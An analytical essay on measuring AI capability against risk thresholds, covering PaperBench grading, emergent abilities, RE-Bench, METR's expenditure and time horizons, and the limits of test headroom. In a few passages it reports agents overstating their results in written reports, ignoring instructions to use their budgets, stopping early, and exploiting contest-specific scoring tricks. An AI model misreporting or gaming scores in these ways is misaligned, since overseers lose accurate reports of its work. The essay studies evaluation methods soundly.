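The ten-step table assumes that failures are independent. If they are not, a model that passes 95% of steps on average could complete the whole task anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. The rate is 50% if no attempt contains more than one failure, and 95% if every failed attempt fails all ten steps. An evaluator who has only the average cannot tell where in this range the model falls.

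Now suppose the steps are uneven, and a model always succeeds at nine of them but succeeds at the tenth only 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 91%, which would imply a completion rate of 39% if all the steps were equally hard, but the true rate is 10%. If the next model masters the tenth step, the completion rate rises from 10% to 100% while the average rises by only 9 points. Multiplying the separate success rates gives the right answer here, so DeepMind's method works for uneven steps, though not for dependent ones.

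*PaperBenchX* shows this kind of bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% on building the scientific model and 69% on running it, but only 53% on showing that the results supported the paper's claim. Across all ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both building and running, but only 53 of those were full reproductions. Developers who publish the score for each stage, rather than only the average, give readers a better idea of what is holding a model back.

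Developers can also test a suspected bottleneck by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a test in which the model must pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target. Biological experiments are slow and expensive, and errors compound over many steps, so one step with a low success rate can make a project fail. OpenAI therefore set an indicative threshold of 30% on this step as part of its test for Critical biological capability, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored below it.

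Rubric weights depend on judgement. In the invented example, raising the weight of matching numbers from 2 to 8 cuts the agent's score from 42% to 17%, although its work is the same. PaperBench weights each requirement by its importance, which may not match its difficulty, so ten points in one part of the scale may take far more ability than ten points in another. It also counts each paper equally, although the smallest rubric has 94 entries and the largest has 2,551. A developer that sets a threshold on such a score has to fix the weights first, since it could otherwise move a model across the threshold by changing them.

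Graders also make mistakes. An expert would need tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, at about $66 per submission. It agreed with human graders on 83% of requirements, compared with about half for random guessing. If it were wrong on 17% of requirements regardless of whether the agent had met them, a perfect submission would score 83% and a worthless one 17%. Several models scored under 10%, so the grader must be more reliable on very poor work. The human-graded submissions were only partial replications, so nobody knows whether it is also more reliable on nearly perfect work. A threshold decision may depend on a few points in that range.

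*PaperBenchX* uses GPT-5.6 Sol to grade requirements that need scientific judgement, but GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the ten agents and came fourth. Automatic checks cover units, numerical consistency and other things a program can verify, but a model that grades its own work may miss the same errors it missed while doing the work. Rubrics can also reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a requirement. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on one of its medical benchmarks, which lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 56.6 to 54.0.

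### Are sudden jumps in ability real?

How useful partial credit is as a warning depends on whether the parts of a task improve gradually. AI researchers have argued about a version of this question since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once size or computing power passes some level. On such tasks, models perform no better than chance until they reach that level, then do much better.

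Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. As the ten-step table shows, if a model gets credit only when all ten parts of an answer are right, it can improve steadily on each part while its completion rate stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They accepted that some genuine jumps might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

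Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two sets of exam questions, using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three improved abruptly once the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared how well models that differed only in their random starting point could add numbers longer than those they had trained on. The models' scores still formed separate clusters under a continuous measure. That measure depends on the model's worst error in the answer, much as completing a long task depends on its hardest step. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in a small model's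 training.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, argues that Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump too strictly. They required the difference between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the median difference between one model and the next. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would reach a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation, that still show jumps when performance is measured differently.

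Both sides are probably right about different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, and partial credit removes these jumps. The replies show that single skills can also appear abruptly, and partial credit gives little warning when a task can't be completed without one of them. Most of this evidence comes from short questions and small models, so it is unclear how often the long tasks in capability tests depend on such skills.

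A jump in scores caused by all-or-nothing scoring can matter as much for a risk threshold as any other jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of measure depends partly on what it means to master a task. An attacker who needs all ten steps of a task gains little from a model that usually completes eight, but a great deal from one that usually completes all ten. The completion rate correctly shows this change as a jump, even if every underlying skill improved smoothly. Evaluators therefore need the completion rate to judge whether a model has reached such a threshold, and the scores for the separate steps to tell whether it is getting close.

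## Open-ended tasks with continuous scores

Partial credit helps a test distinguish between models that do not complete a task, but hardly helps it distinguish between those that do. An open-ended task, such as making a program faster, has no end point, because someone may always find a faster version. But a developer cannot relate a running time of 25 seconds to a risk threshold without knowing how fast people could make the same program.

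### Scaling a result against human work

RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that METR published in November 2024, solved this with two fixed points. Each task starts from a working but poor solution, which scores 0. The designers also wrote a strong reference solution, which scores 1. Other results fall in proportion, so a model that beats the reference scores above 1:

scaled score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

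Whether such a scale has an upper limit depends on what goes into the formula. Suppose the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference version takes 50.

| Running time | Score from seconds | Score from the logarithm of seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 50 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 25 seconds | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 second | 1.98 | 6.6 |

If the score were linear in seconds, even a program that finished instantly would score only 2. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the running time adds a point, so the score has no maximum. RE-Bench uses logarithms for its two tasks about running time. Two of its other tasks have a maximum score because their raw result is a percentage.

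METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at open-ended tasks, and about a quarter of the attempts matched or beat the reference solution. How AI agents from 2024 compared with the experts depended on the time allowed. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, but they soon stopped producing good ideas. A threshold such as "matches human experts" therefore means little on an open-ended task unless it comes with a time limit.

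Models have since overtaken people on many such tasks, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's automated research tasks. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 lists AI research tasks with the score a person reached after a fixed time, such as 8 or 40 hours, and the model passes if it beats that score.

A pass mark like this loses most of the advantage of a continuous score. Suppose a model's scores across runs follow a bell curve, and evaluators want to estimate the average. If the average is exactly at the pass mark, the scores carry 1.6 times as much Fisher information about it as a record of passes and failures. If the average is two standard deviations above the mark, they carry 7.6 times as much, and at three standard deviations, 69 times. At three standard deviations the model passes nearly every run, so its pass rate would look saturated even though its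 scores could still distinguish it from better models.

### What a one-percent speed-up costs

A pass mark also ignores how much it cost a model to reach its score. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that accounts for this cost, called the expenditure horizon. Evaluators plot the improvement that an agent achieves at each level of spending, and do the same for people. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. The agent achieves more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

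METR estimated how much human work a one-percent speed-up takes in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contestants estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours and produced a combined improvement of 9.8%, or 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and raised those estimates by 58% to match what the contestants reported. Its final estimate was 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

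Six AI models then started from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and could each spend up to $10,000 on computing and model fees over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, giving it an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, giving it a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. With $5,000, people would on average have made training 2% faster, a larger improvement than any of the models achieved in a whole run.

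These horizons depend heavily on the human figure, and METR recalculated them under two other assumptions. The last column shows the speed-up at which the curves cross, calculated from the horizons.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Speed-up where the curves cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.12% and 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.3% and 0.9% |
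| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.4% and 0.9% |

METR expected the speed-up at the crossing to be fairly stable even if the human estimate was wrong. It is stable between the second and third rows, but between the first and second it changes roughly elevenfold for Opus 4.8. If people are even somewhat more productive than METR assumed, the horizons could shrink to almost nothing. The estimate may also be wrong in the other direction, because it leaves out the work of researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed. A developer could use these figures to compare models, but a risk threshold of, say, $5,000 would be too sensitive to the human estimate to act on.

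The test also has a narrow scope. The contest involves a model with 124 million parameters, and METR (2026) warns that training one with more than 100 billion is probably very different. The horizon covers only agents working alone, although people working with AI might do better than people or agents alone. The test also did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*).

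### Noise and tricks

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. This happened because training times vary by chance, and an agent that tries many versions keeps the ones that happened to run fast. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If they were all equally fast and each measured time typically varied by 0.3%, the best would appear about 0.9% faster than it was, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's whole gain. METR therefore timed every promising solution at least 40 times, which cuts the chance variation to about a sixth.

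Prime Intellect, an AI company, counted training steps instead of seconds in its own version of the speedrun, so that variation in running time wouldn't affect scores. Its agents start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest human record claim is 2,600. The public leaderboard had accepted the same starting method at 3,250 steps, under a looser check. That 40-step difference is 6% of the gap between the starting method and the claimed record, so the scale's starting point depends slightly on how strict the check is.

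Some of the gains in METR's runs were real but wouldn't help anyone train another model. For example, models stopped training as soon as the result reached the target, or froze part of the network just before then, which lowers the time only in this contest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. If only those changes counted, the models' horizons would be at most about $2,250 and $1,250, respectively. The maintainer called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs", but described one of GPT-5.5's, a faster way of loading data, as the "coolest one".

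Tricks that exploit the scoring matter more as scores rise. A trick can earn at most full marks on a test with a maximum score, but on an open-ended scale it can score far above any honest solution, and a developer might mistake that for a leap in capability. Somebody has to inspect the top-scoring solutions before their scores count, which brings back some of the human effort that automatic scoring was meant to save.

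### Matching a method the model has not seen

Tuning an existing program is a small part of AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It based the test on a recent human paper that the models had not seen in training. The paper introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents had to find their own improvement, and their score was their gain divided by the gain from the human method.

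GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their results in their written reports. Two newer models did better but did not match the human method. They already knew about that method, so their scores do not measure invention.

Epoch AI chose a published method for the comparison, and researchers mostly publish what worked, so the 15% score does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is 15% as good as a researcher. If ten research groups look for a better training method and one succeeds, a comparison with that group gives little information about how the other nine would have scored. METR's estimate for the speedrun is fairer in this respect because contestants counted the hours they spent on failed ideas, which made up most of their time.

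Scores can exceed 100%, since an agent could find a better method than the human one. But each human method works as a test only for models trained before it became known, so evaluators need a new one for almost every generation of models. The next paper's improvement may not be equally hard to find.

### Work that people have to judge

Much research has no running time or error rate to improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges, ranging from breaking into METR's own computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did markedly worse on those that called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

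In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that require judgement alongside a longer set of timed ones. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments.

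The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This and the previous statement can both be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one METR would use. The bar would then be a poor risk threshold, because a model could pass it before its work had any value to researchers. The ratings show improvement over the year, but a handful of verbal grades is not enough to measure how large it was. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

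Conference reviewers' grades also provide a ready-made scale. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that in the experiment with two unpublished AI papers, the original authors gave the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, one declared its work finished seven hours early, and their own automatic reviews never recommended acceptance. A low grade is weaker evidence of inability when an agent stops early than when it uses all its time and money. METR had the same problem in the speedrun and set up its software to push agents to continue. In the paper experiment, however, the agents ignored instructions to use up their budgets, a failing that would also matter at work. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and Normal Tech acknowledges that they may have preferred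 their own approach to the question.

A developer can avoid an abstract scale by asking whether a model's work would be good enough from an employee. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI did this with six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. An employee standard is close to the wording of thresholds about replacing staff, but a pass-or-fail test at that level would leave no headroom above it.

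Scores based on human judgement have a ceiling even when the rating scale does not. Suppose evaluators test how well a model rates arguments by comparing its ratings with a human panel's. If two independent panels' ratings correlate at 0.64, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with either panel's at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64, because the panels make errors. A model that reaches 0.8 cannot score higher on this test, and evaluators cannot tell whether its remaining disagreements with the panel are its own errors or the panel's.

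### Problems nobody has solved

Mathematics offers open-ended tasks whose scoring depends little on a judge's taste. After FrontierMath's Tier 4, Epoch AI collected open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and wrote programs to check proposed answers. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research, and kept their proofs encrypted until AI systems had a chance to try the questions.

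First Proof contains only questions known to have answers that people could find. On an open problem, a model may fail because the statement is false, because no proof exists, or because the proof is beyond every known method. Ten failures on open problems are therefore much weaker evidence of a model's limits than ten failures on First Proof. A success on either is strong evidence for a rule-in.

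Once a problem's solution becomes public, later models may learn it in training, so evaluators have to remove the problem from the test. Removing solved problems can make a better model score lower. Suppose a collection has 20 problems and the first model solves the eight easiest, for a score of 40%. A better model could have solved 12 of the original 20, but it is tested only on the 12 that remain and solves four of them, for 33%. Evaluators can report the running total of 12 out of 20, but they can no longer check that the better model could have solved the first eight unaided.

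In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A test designer might well have chosen this problem as a top level that would last. More proofs followed quickly, some from Google, as Zvi's *AI #196* describes. Plenty of hard problems remain, but nobody knows which are harder than the Riemann hypothesis was, so evaluators can't tell how many levels of headroom remain above it. How long a problem has been open is a poor measure of difficulty, because it also depends on how many people worked on it.

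The proof was also joint work, so it does not show what Claude can do alone. And developers choose which attempts to announce. If a company reports three solved problems without saying how many the model tried, readers cannot calculate a success rate.

The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A solved problem can thus become an open-ended task scored by the length of the proof, although shortening a proof tests a different skill from finding one.

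### Where the range runs out

A scale with no maximum can still stop separating models, most obviously because of physical limits. A program that must read 300 gigabytes from memory that delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second needs at least 0.1 seconds. If the best existing version takes 0.12 seconds, no model can make it more than 1.2 times as fast, even though the logarithmic score has no upper bound. Designers can often calculate such a limit in advance, and the task's headroom can be no larger than the distance from the threshold to that limit.

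Progress usually gets expensive long before it reaches a physical limit. In the early months of the speedrun, a one-percent improvement cost about $200 of human work, less than a tenth of what it cost later, mainly because contestants could still borrow known techniques. After that, the cost stayed surprisingly level while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR doubts that it would stay level over a wider range. METR is reassured that training a model of this quality has become about 700 times more efficient since GPT-2. The steady recent cost is better evidence of room for improvement, because past gains that large could equally mean that most of the good ideas are gone.

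AI agents use up the easy improvements too. METR expects an agent's horizon to be shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on, and at least one record before METR's starting point came from an AI. A later model that starts from a later record could therefore score lower than its predecessor without being less capable. For a fair comparison, evaluators have to start both models from the same record and make sure the newer one has not learned later solutions. When METR started runs from the 12th record, it found that the models had already seen later solutions in training.

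The budget is another limit, because a run that stops at $10,000 cannot directly show an expenditure horizon above that amount, which is only 1.6 doublings above Opus 4.8's $3,300. The $14,400 horizon in the earlier table presumably comes from extending the agent's curve beyond what it spent. Each further doubling of the measurable range doubles the cost per run.

When evaluators convert a success rate into a scale with no upper limit, the number of runs still limits the score they can demonstrate. METR describes one such scale, which counts the nines in a model's reliability. A 90% success rate scores 1, 99% scores 2, 99.9% scores 3, and so on. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% reliable takes 299 successes in a row, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000, so an evaluator limited to 300 runs can demonstrate a score of 2 but not 3.

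### Placing a threshold on a scale without an end

The most useful way to place a threshold on such a scale is to convert each score into the hours of work a person would need to reach it. Opus 4.8's 1.5% speed-up corresponds to about 24 hours of a contestant's time. If a developer set its threshold at 160 hours, the threshold would correspond to a speed-up of about 10%, and Opus 4.8 would be 2.7 doublings in hours below it.

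The range above the threshold then depends on how far anyone has measured the human curve. In the speedrun, the stretch where progress takes a steady amount of work covers roughly 1,300 hours, which is three doublings above 160 hours. Agents that start near the beginning of that stretch have plenty of measured human work ahead of them, but they may have memorised it. If they start near the end, almost none is left, and evaluators have to guess how the human curve continues. The test's usable headroom is therefore well below three doublings for models trained on recent data.

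Other thresholds are rates, such as the doubled pace of progress in Anthropic's policy. A rate also has no upper limit, but that does not help a developer decide which side of the threshold a model is on. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up about twofold, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

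Expenditure horizons grow as agents improve, but once an agent beats people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon has no finite value. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research under many developers' definitions. Because the horizon stops being finite at a threshold defined that way, evaluators could use it to track models approaching the threshold but not to measure how far past it they were.

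For the stage when agents have overtaken people everywhere, METR suggests dividing what a person would have to spend to reach a fixed score by what the agent spends. If people need $25,000 for a 10% speed-up and an agent needs $2,500, the ratio is 10. This ratio can keep growing, so a developer could set a threshold at 1 or 10 and still have headroom. The developer would also have to specify the score, because an agent may be ten times cheaper than a person for a 1% speed-up and unable to reach 10% at any price.

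## Time horizons: difficulty measured by human working time

Hours of human work can also serve as the scale for a whole test. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and reports the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A developer can compare that length directly with a threshold expressed in working time, such as research tasks that take a professional 40 hours.

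### From timed people to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 16 hours and a fourth gives up, the task's length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16, or about 5 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 7.3 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt, and it suits a scale on which every doubling counts as one step. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for each of those.

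An AI agent then attempts each task several times, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR typically made eight attempts per task in early 2026, and METR gives six in a later description. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores. The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty and a separate slope for each model. Setting *P* to 80% gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

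For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Each doubling of task length lowers the model's log-odds of success by 0.4. The fitted curve predicts success on 91% of 15-minute tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can have a chance of success well above or below 50% on a particular 12-hour task. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

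METR counts only coherent pieces of work as single tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Test designers therefore can't extend the scale by stringing short tasks together.

### A suite that ends at 30 hours

The formula can produce a horizon of any length, but there are no data beyond the longest task. METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, 14 of which took people at least eight hours. For version 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take at least eight hours and none takes more than 30. It consists of 157 tasks from HCAST (METR's collection of software tasks), 66 very short tasks and five tasks from RE-Bench.

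The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released weeks later, the upper bound was 5.5 times the estimate. The last column of the table shows how far each model's upper bound lies below a 40-hour threshold.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doublings from upper bound to 40 hours |
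|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 4.5 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | −0.7 |

A test can rule out a threshold only if the whole interval lies below it. Version 1.1 could therefore rule out a 40-hour horizon for Opus 4.5 but not for Opus 4.6, although the best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 1.7 doublings short of 40 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR emphasized at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

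Some of the early figures were also too high. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallow curve overstates the 50% horizon. Suppose a model solves 73% of four-hour tasks, which is one logit above even odds. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7, the model's success rate falls to 50% at about 11 hours. If each doubling lowers them by only 0.4, it falls to 50% at about 23 hours. A suite with few tasks of that length cannot establish which slope is right. According to METR, removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the other rows of the table date from January, so the horizons of the newest models among them may be somewhat overstated.

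On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. (Five is not the number of tasks longer than 16 hours, which METR's announcement of the suite does not give.)

If we treat version 1.1 as usable up to 16 hours, it has one doubling of headroom above an 8-hour threshold but falls 1.3 doublings short of a 40-hour threshold. Even if the test worked perfectly up to its 30-hour maximum, it would still not reach 40 hours.

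Nguyen and Fithian note that the measurements on METR's chart ended with Mythos in May. If time horizons had kept doubling every 3.6 months from there, they would have reached about 55 hours by late November, nearly twice the length of the longest task.

### Tasks that take weeks

METR estimates that the timed tasks it added on 20 November 2026 would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

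The listed lengths of very long tasks are estimates. In version 1.1, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors of that size, a task listed at 160 hours could easily take 40 to 640 hours, and a level that seems to be two doublings above a 40-hour threshold could be at the threshold. If the errors are independent, averaging over 16 tasks reduces the typical error from about 1.5 doublings to about 0.4. But averaging doesn't help if the same few experts overestimate every long task.

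Epoch AI's programming benchmark MirrorCode also has tasks on the scale of weeks. A single 40-hour week is 0.4 doublings beyond the longest task in version 1.1, and four weeks is 2.4 doublings beyond it. Length may relate to difficulty differently at this scale. A large program can take weeks to write mainly because it has many parts. If an agent can write and check the parts one at a time, the job is closer to METR's thousand one-hour problems than to a single long task.

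METR's month-long research tasks may already show such a difference. Claude Mythos 5.2 solved most of them, which implies a horizon above 160 hours if a month is 160 hours of work. That is at least 1.5 doublings more than the trend predicts. Progress may have sped up, or the tasks may be easier for AI models than their length suggests. A developer with a threshold of "one month of work" would need to know which, because if the tasks are easier, a model could cross the threshold on the test long before it could do a typical month of research.

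### How fast horizons double

To convert headroom into months, a developer needs the doubling time. METR's own estimates vary with the suite and with the starting year:

| Period | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days (6.4 months), with old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

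Two doublings of headroom last almost 13 months at the slowest of these rates and less than six at the fastest. The rates differ between the suites because of the tasks as well as the models. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the tasks it added probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

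shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, argues that exponential growth follows almost automatically from the method. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, METR tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to improve at exactly this kind of task. A commenter on the post replied that many other curves produce the same exponential trend.

The reply addresses the shape of the curve but not the spacing of the tasks. If a suite has ten tasks for every doubling of length, and the best model solves ten more of them every four months, its horizon will double every four months. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore compatible with steady progress through the list of tasks. This result isn't circular, since progress could have stalled or sped up, and as Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the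 horizons. A developer needs to know how many doublings models gain per year, and the data show that within the suite's range.

Predicting the next year is harder. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reports that predictions made in mid-January about AI's software engineering abilities in 2026 already seemed much too conservative by February.

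### Twelve hours or five

In March 2026, METR tested how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. It focused on Opus 4.6, then the top model and therefore the closest to the suite's upper limit. The table shows the model's horizons under several reasonable methods. Some figures are calculated from the percentage changes METR reported.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
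| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

All of these estimates are within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so METR had not understated its uncertainty, but they all lie in the lower part of it. A developer with a threshold at 8 hours would conclude from the first two rows that Opus 4.6 had passed the threshold, and from the other three that it had not. The shared slope is arguably the best method, since it best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

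A handful of tasks accounts for most of the difference between Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on the full suite and its 7-hour horizon on the private tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 scored much higher than Opus 4.5 on four of those five, in one case rising from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems.

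Errors in METR's estimates of task length make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If several tasks really take 10 hours but METR's estimates err in both directions, the ones listed at 20 hours are overestimates, and a model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. METR estimated the effect by adding more random errors to the task lengths, measuring the change in the horizon, and extrapolating back to zero error. This correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third on average, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. As a simpler check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which reduced recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

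METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of this. The slope explains why. If a model attempts 31 independent long tasks near its horizon, it solves about half of them, and the standard error of its estimated ability is 0.36 logits. When each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.4, that error equals 0.9 doublings, and the 95% interval for the horizon extends by a factor of more than three in each direction. Narrowing the interval to half a doubling each way would take nearly 400 such tasks. The slope is shallow partly because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty for an AI model.

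Nguyen and Fithian found that replacing the straight-line relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve made little difference for the strongest models and mainly changed the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match a rescaled version of Nguyen and Fithian's own ability scores, more closely than their improved horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where the hours on its axis are wrong. That is enough to rank models, but not to reliably tell whether a model has crossed a threshold stated in hours.

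### The people behind the hours

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" for its human times. The whole dataset is not tiny, with more than 800 human attempts. But the objection is strong for tasks of eight hours or more, because the lengths of most such tasks are estimates. Thresholds for AI research concern work of at least that length.

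Such estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task whose easy version is listed in METR's data at 18 hours and whose hard version is listed at 10. Measured times can also mislead. The contributor says a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would get about the same recorded time as one that takes them 1 to 100 hours. This is probably because few people finish the slower attempts, and only successful attempts count.

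ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail. The correction for errors in task lengths moves horizons in the opposite direction. If we apply both corrections to Opus 4.6 in turn, its horizon is about 10 or 11 hours, close to the original estimate.

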